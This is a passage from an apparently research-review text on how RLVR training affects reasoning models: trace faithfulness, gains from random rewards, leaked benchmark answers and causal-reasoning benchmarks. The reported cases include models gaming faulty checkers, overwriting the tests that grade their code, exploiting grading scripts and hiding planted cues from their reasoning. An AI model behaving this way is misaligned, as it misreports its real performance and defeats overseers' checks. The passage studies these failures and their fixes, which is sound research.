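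The causal-importance reward has a different weakness. The measure doesn't remove an answer stated in the trace, so a model can score well by writing down a guess and then repeating it. Nothing in the question makes that particular guess likely, so its probability stays low until the model writes it down. This seems to have happened in one of the paper's examples, where a model trained with this reward was asked how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It listed 39 apparently arbitrary three-digit numbers and then answered 557.

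Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards on another model, Gemma-3-4B, in *CRoS* and found that this kind of behaviour was common. They trained it on a logic task and a number puzzle, then tested it on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Traces averaged 316 tokens with the causal-importance reward, compared with 1,890 with the outcome reward alone. Another language model classified only 31% of the steps as informative with the causal-importance reward, compared with 52% with the outcome reward alone. Yu and colleagues think the model learned to leave out useful information, so that its answer became closer to a guess and changed wherever the trace was cut.

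They propose scrambling the steps instead of removing them. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, their score is

CRoS = ℓ(answer | question, trace) − average of ℓ(answer | question, scrambled trace).

A high score means the order of the steps matters. Because reordering keeps every step, a model can't raise the score just by making its trace less informative. But a frozen copy of the original model calculates these probabilities, so the score measures how much that copy depends on the order, not how much the model in training does.

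The next table shows results on the unfamiliar puzzles from the larger of the two tests, with 500 problems of each kind. It also shows how often each model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested and, when it did, how often its trace acknowledged the hint.

| Reward for Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy on new puzzles | Gave in to hint | Acknowledged hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 10.6% | 20.2% |
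| Outcome only | 43.6% | 13.9% | 18.8% |
| Outcome and causal importance | 35.4% | 19.1% | 10.7% |
| Outcome and sufficiency | 40.6% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Outcome and CRoS | 44.9% | 21.8% | 34.0% |

The causal-importance reward eliminated the gain on new puzzles, although accuracy on the two training tasks was nearly the same as with the outcome reward (32.5% compared with 34.5%). The Stanford researchers tested only the tasks they had trained on, so they could have missed a loss of this kind. But the effect varied with the training data. When Gemma-3-4B trained on the number puzzle alone, it scored 43.4% on new puzzles with the causal-importance reward and 39.2% with the outcome reward.

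The advantage of CRoS over the outcome reward is also small. It was 5.0 points in the paper's main test, which had 100 problems of each kind, and 1.3 points in the larger test.

CRoS made the model more likely to acknowledge hints but also more likely to follow them. If the last two columns cover the same questions, we can multiply them to estimate how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it. The result is about 11% with the outcome reward and 14% with CRoS. Making an answer depend more on its trace therefore doesn't make the model resistant to irrelevant suggestions, which can enter the trace too.

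*Drop the Act* (2026) proposes another way to use early answers. It finds the first point in a trace at which the model can already give the right answer, and labels the later steps as unnecessary. A small classifier learns to recognise such steps from the model's internal activity, and GRPO then withholds the reward from traces that the classifier flags. This may discourage useful checks that come after the model can already give the right answer.

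### Random steps and missing steps

Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, and concluded that RLVR strengthens genuine causal links. The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do, because the improvement in Fu and colleagues' run came from the planted hint affecting the answer less, not from the reasoning steps affecting it more. The Stanford researchers didn't plant hints, so their results don't contradict the finding that the hint's effect weakened.

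The two groups also interfere with the trace differently. Fu and colleagues replace the steps with random ones, which shows whether a bad trace can mislead the model. The other group cuts the trace short, which shows whether the model needs it. Suppose a model can do a sum without written steps but follows any steps it sees. Random steps will make its answers wrong, while cutting the trace will barely affect them. A model that needs written steps but starts again when they look wrong will show the opposite pattern.

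They also measure different outcomes. Fu and colleagues count correct answers, whereas causal importance is based on the probability of the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct.

The two studies trained and tested on almost entirely different problems. Fu and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and tested it on arithmetic, mathematics and logic. The Stanford researchers tested each kind of puzzle after training on that kind, and most of their puzzles were algorithmic. A small model may be able to learn to perform a fixed operation on a tiny matrix without written reasoning, but it is much less likely to learn to solve varied competition problems that way.

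The two studies are most comparable on competition mathematics, where their results go in opposite directions. Causal importance more than doubled on the hardest MATH problems, while the effect of random steps on MATH500 fell by about a fifth in Fu and colleagues' run. Both results could be right if training makes a model rely more on having a trace but also makes it better at rejecting a nonsensical one. Applying both tests to the same trained model would settle the matter, but neither group did this.

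Other work from 2026 raises doubts about whether RLVR protects models from hints. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the outcome reward made Gemma-3-4B slightly more likely to follow a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model followed hints, its traces mentioned them less often as ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics progressed. A modified training method matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on problems without hints, and made the answers depend more on the trace and less directly on the prompt. In both studies the model wrote a new trace after seeing the hint, whereas Fu and colleagues held the trace fixed.

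Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, seem at first to support Fu and colleagues. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models and counted how often the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, the answer changed in 87.5% of removals for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the answer depend on the steps.

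The other models in Basu and Chakraborty's reinforcement-learning group are "DeepSeek-R1" models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 91.3% and 92.5%. DeepSeek-R1 itself is far larger, and its distilled versions come in those sizes. If these models are distilled, the highest scores on this task belong to models trained by imitation, which would undermine the conclusion. The paper also cites a study by Han and colleagues in which RLVR made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

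Removing single sentences can also make a useful trace look useless. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of these problems with written steps and 2% without them, so it needed its trace. Yet removing one sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, presumably because the remaining sentences contained enough to recover the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) similarly finds that only a small share of the steps in a trace influence the answer, and that they are mixed in with many steps that don't, but it cautions that such tests may miss some causal paths.

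### An unused trace and a spurious correlation

A model that doesn't use its trace can still answer without relying on a spurious correlation, because language models do a lot of computation before they write a token. For example, a model asked to rotate a two-by-two matrix may work out internally where each number goes, then write a vague sentence about rotating matrices. Its answer still depends on the genuine features of the problem, which are the numbers in the matrix and the angle of rotation.

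When GPT-4 did addition in Bao and colleagues' experiments, its written steps didn't produce the answers, but the answers were too accurate to have come from a superficial pattern.

The Stanford researchers suggest that on matrix problems their model learned "shortcuts that bypass explicit step-by-step execution". A shortcut in this sense is any method that skips the written steps, even a valid calculation. They didn't test whether the model relied on features that merely correlate with the right answer. That test would require changing those features without changing the problem's logic, as Zhang and colleagues did when they balanced the number of rules in BERT's puzzles.

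A spurious correlation is harder to find when the model's reasoning trace doesn't determine its answer. If the model picks its answer from a superficial feature of the puzzle and then writes a plausible explanation, reading the explanation won't reveal the feature. The trace is also poor evidence that the model used a sound method.

A trace can also score well on both measures without being valid. The Stanford paper illustrates the improvement on MATH with a problem about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. This region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. After RLVR, the model's trace was longer and more detailed, but it described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. The answer follows from the trace, and a second model could reproduce it without seeing the question. The outcome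 reward would also count it as correct.

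## When the shortcut earns the reward

In the two-strategy model, RLVR strengthens a shortcut that earns more reward than the derivation and creates no pressure to remove one that earns the same. Both cases occur in practice. A model may have memorized the answer to a problem, a flawed argument may lead to the right answer, or the checker may accept any response that contains a certain word.

### Higher scores from random rewards

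The debate about remembered answers began with a strange result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, but replaced the usual reward with ones that carried little or no information about the right answer. The table shows the model's gains in percentage points.

| What earned the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
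| The right answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The model started at 49.4% on MATH500, and training with random rewards raised its score to about 71%. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewarding right answers worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

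Shao and colleagues call a reward spurious when it has little or nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The word here describes the training signal, whereas a spurious correlation is a link in the data. A perfectly accurate reward can still strengthen a shortcut, just as a random reward might happen to strengthen a sound method.

The two-strategy model predicts no gain from coin-flip rewards. Every strategy earns 0.5 on average, so r_g − r_s is zero and training favors neither strategy. Something the model leaves out must explain the improvement.

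Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It got 60.9% of MATH500 problems right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. But if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have added only 0.25 × 32.9 = 8.2 points. Even a complete switch to code would have added only 11.5 points, about half the gain from coin-flip rewards.

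Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise its score before any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in an online critique of several reinforcement-learning papers including this one, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

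### Recall of leaked test answers

Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included widely used mathematics benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

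If the model had memorised the answers, it is unclear why it originally scored only 49.4%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model more likely to retrieve answers it already stores. The paper compares the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards.

One piece of evidence for recall is a change in perplexity. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of the MATH500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. This pattern alone doesn't show recall, because a model that was getting better at mathematics would also assign higher probability to right answers. But on LiveMathBench, whose problems Yan and colleagues treat as free of leaks, both perplexities stayed high. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose.

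Yan and colleagues then tested where in the network the retrieval happens. They copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, layer by layer, and checked whether the original model then gave the right answers. The MLP blocks, which earlier research links to stored facts, recovered more right answers than the attention heads did. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped suddenly at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and that later layers adapt to it.

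To test this, they put the original weights back into the MLP blocks of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on supposedly leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva, while accuracy on the LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%.

The paper's weak point is how it identifies leaked questions. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve would also meet that criterion. The original model scored 78% on the MATH500 group in this test, although by definition it should have failed these questions. It could probably already answer many of them some of the time.

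Yan and colleagues also ran a more selective test, using a detector that reads layer 19 and estimates whether the model is recalling an answer. When the detector fired, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. The detector fired on 79 of 128 MATH500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model lost 19 of the 128 right answers. It never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 questions or on 100 from LiveMathBench, so the intervention didn't take place and the scores on those two sets couldn't change.

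These experiments are good evidence that recall contributes to the gains on MATH500, but weaker evidence that it explains most of them. The other 109 right answers stayed correct after the intervention, and may depend on memories stored elsewhere or on something other than memory. Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly after training with spurious rewards, and the same questions improved whichever reward the researchers used. Yan and colleagues think the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

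Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models and tested them on MATH500, so leaked answers could also affect their measurements. A model that recalls the answer to a problem doesn't need the numbers in it, so an extra number may not mislead it. If GRPO strengthened recall, it could have narrowed the NoOp gap without making the model any better at telling relevant numbers from irrelevant ones. Nobody has tested this, but an easy way to do so would be to repeat the measurement on problems written after the models' training.

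### Explanations that don't need leaked answers

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in proportion to its current value. At the usual setting of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, such as writing code. This might include recalling answers, so clipping and leakage can both contribute to the gains.

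Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times, and its score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This calculation is less convincing than the training runs because it compares the sizes of the two parts but not their directions. With random rewards, the larger part averages out to zero over many updates, so a small bias that always points the same way could outweigh it.

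Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of G attempts of which n are right, they define the damage as the advantage that the right answers should have received but didn't. On average it is

n(G − n)/G.

With 12 right answers out of 16, the average damage is 12 × 4 / 16 = 3. An accurate reward would have given those answers a total advantage of 12 × (1 − 12/16), which is also 3. (These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) The average damage therefore cancels the whole benefit, and the same is true for every n. A group with 4 right answers has the same average damage as one with 12. The theory may help explain why some models' scores fluctuate more than others', but it doesn't explain why random rewards would improve any model on average.

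They also claim that the gains extend beyond leaked data, because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved too. Without clipping, it went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 in 100 steps before training became unstable, and it also improved with clipping. This shows that the gains aren't unique to Qwen. However, Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH500, so it isn't a test on clean data.

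Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested models on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When trained on the later version's responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. When trained on the earlier version's responses, they gained an average of 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively.

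In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no questions to practise solving or recalling, so it seems more likely that training made it readier to follow the instruction. However, the 68.5% comes from an exceptional run, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, which the random reward was supposed to leave out. The averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

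So leaked answers aren't necessary for random rewards to help, although they probably add to the gains on MATH500. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. A rise in a Qwen model's score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to reason better, even when the reward was accurate.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

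A model can also earn the outcome reward with a bad argument. How often this happens depends on what counts as a bad argument, because reasoning models often try an approach, make a mistake and abandon it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on one another, reports that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer and only 6.0% contributed to a correct one.

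Two other studies counted flaws in traces with right answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 traces reached the right answer but contained an error, and the argument for the answer failed in only two of those. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models examined solutions by the model nemotron-3-super to AIME 2026 problems. The panel found 0.17 fatal defects per trace when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong, so at most 17% of the traces with right answers had a fatal defect. The two estimates of how often the argument fails, under 1% and up to 17%, come from different problems and judges.

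These rates describe finished models, so they don't show whether RLVR made flawed reasoning more or less common. Lu and colleagues compared traces before and after RLVR on probability problems, using o4-mini to find the mistakes. Errors in copying numbers generally became rarer, but arithmetic errors fell only slightly. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, traces with arithmetic errors often still earned the reward on some types of problem. o4-mini was unreliable at judging arithmetic, agreeing with a human check in 23 of 30 cases.

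In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO repeatedly on just eight problems. A model can earn the full reward on these by memorizing the eight answers instead of deriving them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. The Llama model gained 10.8 points on MATH500 and the Qwen model 29.7.

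Throughout training, another language model judged whether each trace justified its answer. On mathematics, the traces supported a much smaller share of Llama's right answers than of Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers and writing reasoning that didn't lead to them. Leaked test problems may have inflated Qwen's gain on MATH500, but Qwen also gained more than Llama on a set of hard science questions, 10.5 points compared with 3.9.

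Grading the steps as well as the answer makes the reward depend on the reasoning, but the model may learn to fool the grader, as happened with the reward for causal importance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model that grades individual steps supplied the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment, 43% of the reward that a model had gained from such a grader disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, so the grader had partly been rewarding the wording.

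Combining outcome and step rewards seems to work better than rewarding steps alone. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B's traces scored 0.22 for validity and often contradicted themselves when the reward depended only on the steps. Validity rose to 0.60 when the outcome supplied a tenth of the reward. Gupta and Joshi also describe a method that uses the step grader only when every attempt in a group has failed. This avoids the exploitation because step scores are never compared with a real success.

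### Cues that fool the checker

The shortcut has its largest advantage when the checker approves wrong answers for a reason the model can discover. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that deliberately approved wrong answers if the response contained a certain cue. When the cue was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the cue was "Certainly" at the start of the response, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A cue that worked only half the time had no such effect.

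The damage depended on the extra reward from the cue multiplied by how often the model used the cue before training. This product is close to the push in the two-strategy model. A weakness in the checker is therefore harmless if the model never exploits it. A weakness can also do little damage if exploiting it teaches the model no general trick. Some of the unit tests in MBPP, a set of Python problems, accept wrong programs. Training with these tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, because each wrong program passed through a gap specific to one problem's tests.

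Language models used as checkers have weaknesses that nobody planted. One checker tended to approve responses that merely began like reasoning. After a model trained against this checker, 94.3% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Another checker sometimes approved empty responses. In 5 of 10 training runs on MATH problems, the model collapsed, mostly into empty responses and usually within about 170 steps.

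A reader of the trace may not notice when a model uses a less blatant cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained models in environments where a planted cue led to the reward. The models learned to exploit the cues but rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

Distillation can supply the first examples of a shortcut that RLVR then strengthens. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the tests that graded their programs. Six models first learned from a teacher's traces, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without distillation, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. With so few models, the difference in how many cheated means little, but the difference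 in severity fits the idea that a shortcut spreads faster when training starts with examples of it.

In that experiment, training on the teacher's traces introduced the shortcut, and training with the outcome reward then made it dominant. Fu and colleagues expect outcome rewards to have the opposite effect, reducing reliance on spurious correlations.

Recent commercial models also exploit weak checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks graded by simple scripts. The models exploited the scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases. The audit tested finished models, so it doesn't show what reward led to this behavior.

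### Changing the data or the checker

Leaked answers, flawed arguments and planted cues can all earn a model the same reward as a correct derivation, so more training on that reward won't teach the model to prefer the derivation. To change that, developers have to make the shortcut fail more often or make the derivation easier for the model to find.

When answers have leaked, the simplest change is to use new problems. A model can't earn reward by recalling answers to freshly generated arithmetic problems, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards no longer reliably helped on them.

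When a checker tests too little, a stricter one can remove the shortcut's advantage. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models must give a general rule that classifies some examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the label of each example without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. With a checker that also tested the rule on an equivalent version of the problem, the gap between the reward and real success stayed near zero.

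Hardening a checker against known cues is a less complete fix. Researchers retrained the judge that had approved empty responses, using examples of text that fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search still found short texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. For the tool-using models, hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success.

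Another option is to use a trustworthy but more resource-intensive checker for some of the training steps. In the experiment with planted cues, using one every tenth step meant that progress was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse required one every second step. The two-strategy model suggests roughly why. A wrong answer with the cue earns 1 from the faulty checker and 0 from the good one. If the good checker handles a tenth of the steps, such an answer earns 0.9 on average, which is more than the 0.856 a model would earn by solving the problems as well as it did with a sound checker. If the good checker handles half of the steps, the average falls to 0.5. Even then the models kept writing the cue, presumably because adding it to a right answer didn't reduce their reward.

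Developers can also filter the teacher's traces before distillation. In the study where models overwrote their tests, removing the traces in which the teacher earned reward by cheating also kept the student from inheriting the cheating. This requires knowing which successes were real, because the usual filter keeps every trace that earned the reward, including those in which the teacher cheated.

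The other approach is to make the derivation more common before reinforcement learning begins. Rahman and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems. Some copies learned from full reasoning traces that ended in right answers, others from the finished solutions alone. When they then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on the same eight problems, only the copies that had seen full traces improved substantially, and a larger share of those copies' responses had reasoning that supported the answer. The gains were largest when the model had also received extra pretraining on mathematical text. In this case, imitating a teacher made the model less likely to give memorised answers, even though those answers still earned the reward.

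## Problems that state a causal graph

Making a shortcut fail is easiest when a program can calculate both the shortcut's answer and the right one. This is possible for some problems about causes because they state the probabilities and the causal graph (which variables directly affect which others). The typical spurious answer to such a problem comes from treating an association as a causal effect.

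### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The answer differs at each level in the earlier example, where a warm day (A) makes both high ice-cream sales (B) and a burglary (C) more likely.

| Level | Question | Chance of a warm day | Chance of a burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Sales are low today. How likely is a burglary? | 0.2 | 0.26 |
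| Intervention | Somebody keeps sales low whatever the weather. How likely is a burglary? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | Sales were high today. If somebody had kept them low, how likely would a burglary have been? | 0.8 | 0.74 |

In every row, the chance of a burglary is 0.9 times the chance of a warm day plus 0.1 times the chance of a cold one. The rows differ only in the chance of a warm day. In the counterfactual, the high sales that actually occurred are evidence of a warm day, and keeping sales low wouldn't have changed the weather.

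The typical error, answering 0.74 instead of 0.5 when somebody gives ice cream away, comes from using the chance of a warm day given high sales (0.8) instead of the ordinary chance (0.5). If Z stands for the confounders, the right formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum of P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z) over all values of Z,

and the error is to use P(Z | X) in place of P(Z). Statisticians call the correct calculation backdoor adjustment.

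### CLadder and Corr2Cause

CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, covers all three levels. Its generator picks a causal graph, a type of question and some probabilities, calculates the answer, and turns the problem into a short story with a yes-or-no question. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a CLadder dataset of 10,000 questions, which were very hard for the language models of the time. It also describes CausalCoT, a prompt designed to lead a model through the causal reasoning.

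Corr2Cause, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), works in the other direction. Each of its more than 200,000 items gives a causal claim and the correlations among some variables, and the model has to decide whether the claim follows from the correlations. Suppose we know only that A, B and C are all correlated, and that B and C are independent given A. A might cause both B and C, but we would see the same correlations if B caused A and A caused C, so the claim that A causes B doesn't follow.

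Early models did poorly on this task. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits it into a fixed series of smaller questions, one for each step of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. This improved the results of all five models tested.

Reasoning models now do well on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, and GPT-4 scored 71.0% on them. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7%, up from 81.4% without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%, up from 84.4%.

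### Renaming the variables

A model might answer a question about smoking and lung cancer from its training data, without using the stated graph. To test for this, researchers can replace the variable names with invented words or letters. The graph, the numbers and the right answer stay the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on familiar wording. Sgouritsa and colleagues' improvement on Corr2Cause persisted under this test.

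*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) turns renaming into a training method. It separates a problem's events, such as "husbands set the alarm", from its logical form. GPT-4o-mini, following two or three human-written examples, replaces each event with a symbol. A program then assigns each symbol a random capital letter, so that the alarm being set might become K = 1 and the alarm not being set K = 0. The model being trained learns from the reasoning trace and answer in this form, and test questions are converted the same way.

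The letters have to be random because fixed letters could create a new spurious correlation. If A always stood for the cause, the model could learn to treat A as a cause without reading the graph. Lin and colleagues' random names for Sokoban moves worked for the same reason.

Gui and Ji report that models with about 3 billion parameters, trained this way on only 100 examples, beat both ordinary SFT and larger models on CLadder and on a set of logic puzzles. The method assumes that the names don't matter, which is true when a problem states its graph. In everyday causal questions, a reader often relies on the names to work out which way an effect runs.

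### Shortcuts that survive renaming

Current models seem to pass the renaming test. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the original CLadder questions that use nonsense words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary questions. But renaming does not change the sentence templates or the numbers, and Clarke and colleagues found shortcuts in both.

A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, got 86.8% of the questions right from surface features such as the question's length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contains words like "increase". For many questions about an average effect, comparing the first two probabilities is almost always enough, even if the question lists seven. Some other questions ask whether a correlation within a selected group means that one thing affects another. The answer is always no, or yes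 if the question asks whether the correlation means that one thing does not affect the other.

Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned such patterns from public copies of CLadder. When they deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Yet on one question, deleting just "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

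These results show that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but some of them don't fit the proposed explanation. The random forest was no better than chance on counterfactual questions with deterministic rules (48.6%), where GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. The forest scored 100% on the questions about selected groups, so a model that had learned the generator's patterns should have found these easiest, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored only 69.7%. Deleting the graph may also not hide it completely, because the remaining probabilities can show which variables depend on which.

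On another benchmark, CounterBench, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models' success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But if the models had learned the same patterns as the forest, they should have scored above chance too. Scores so close to chance could also mean that something was wrong with the test or the prompt.

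### Reinforcement learning on ten-variable graphs

Lu and colleagues tested whether RLVR improves causal calculations, using problems without story templates. Each problem gives ten yes-or-no variables, a randomly generated causal graph and all the probabilities. The model must calculate the distribution of one variable after an observation, an intervention or, for counterfactuals, an observation followed by an intervention.

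They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 8,000 problems for each level. The reward was

reward = 0.8 × correct answer + 0.2 × correct format.

An answer counted as correct if its probabilities, rounded to two decimal places, were within 0.01 of the right ones. A guess is unlikely to meet this tolerance, whereas a guess on a yes-or-no benchmark has a 50% chance of being right. For comparison, models were also trained by SFT to give the answer directly, without a reasoning trace.

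The table shows accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same level. It leaves out problems in which the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer.

| Level | Model size | Before training, with reasoning | After RLVR | After SFT on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
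| Intervention | 32B | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Association | 3B | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Association | 7B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Association | 32B | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

RLVR beat SFT on association and intervention problems for the two larger models, but did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters and on counterfactuals. Association is harder than intervention in these problems because the model has to reason backwards from an observation to its likely causes, while intervention only requires calculating forwards.

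Whether RLVR does worse than SFT on counterfactuals depends on which problems are included. On the full test set, RLVR beat SFT by 66.2% to 51.0% at 7 billion parameters and by 73.3% to 59.2% at 32 billion. But many of the problems included only in the full set are a poor test of counterfactual reasoning, because a model can solve them while ignoring both the observation and the intervention.

The improvement on intervention problems may also have little to do with interventions. After RLVR on association problems alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on intervention problems, compared with 90.4% after RLVR on intervention problems themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model scored about 97% after either kind of training. The association problems contain no interventions, so most of the gain must come from getting better at calculating probabilities.

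### What changed in the reasoning traces

Lu and colleagues used o4-mini to look for derivation errors in 80 traces per model and level. These errors include treating an intervention as an observation, wrongly assuming two variables are independent, and leaving terms out of a formula. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of traces with such an error fell from 40% to 16% on intervention problems and from 68% to 50% on association problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it stayed at 5% on intervention problems and went from 29% to 28% on association problems.

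One of the researchers checked 30 of the judge's verdicts on derivation errors and agreed with 25. At this error rate, the judge could easily miss a small change, but the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 32 faulty traces to 13 on intervention problems is probably real.

The researchers didn't count each type of error separately, so we can't tell how much less often the models treated an intervention as an observation. Accuracy doesn't show this either. If nothing in the graph affects a variable, observing it and setting it give the same answer, so a model can confuse the two and still be right.

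RLVR also changed how the larger models handled variables that weren't part of the question. A model can sum over every combination of their values at once, or sum them out one or two at a time. Summing over five yes-or-no variables at once takes 32 terms, so mistakes are easy to make. In one trace from before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote only four of the eight terms it needed, and its final probabilities, 0.04 and 0.66, didn't add up to 1.

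On the hardest association problems, RLVR raised the share of traces in which the 7-billion-parameter model worked step by step from 11% to 68%. The share in which it wrote one large sum fell from 63% to 1%. The researcher who checked the judge's verdicts on these strategies agreed with 37 of 40.

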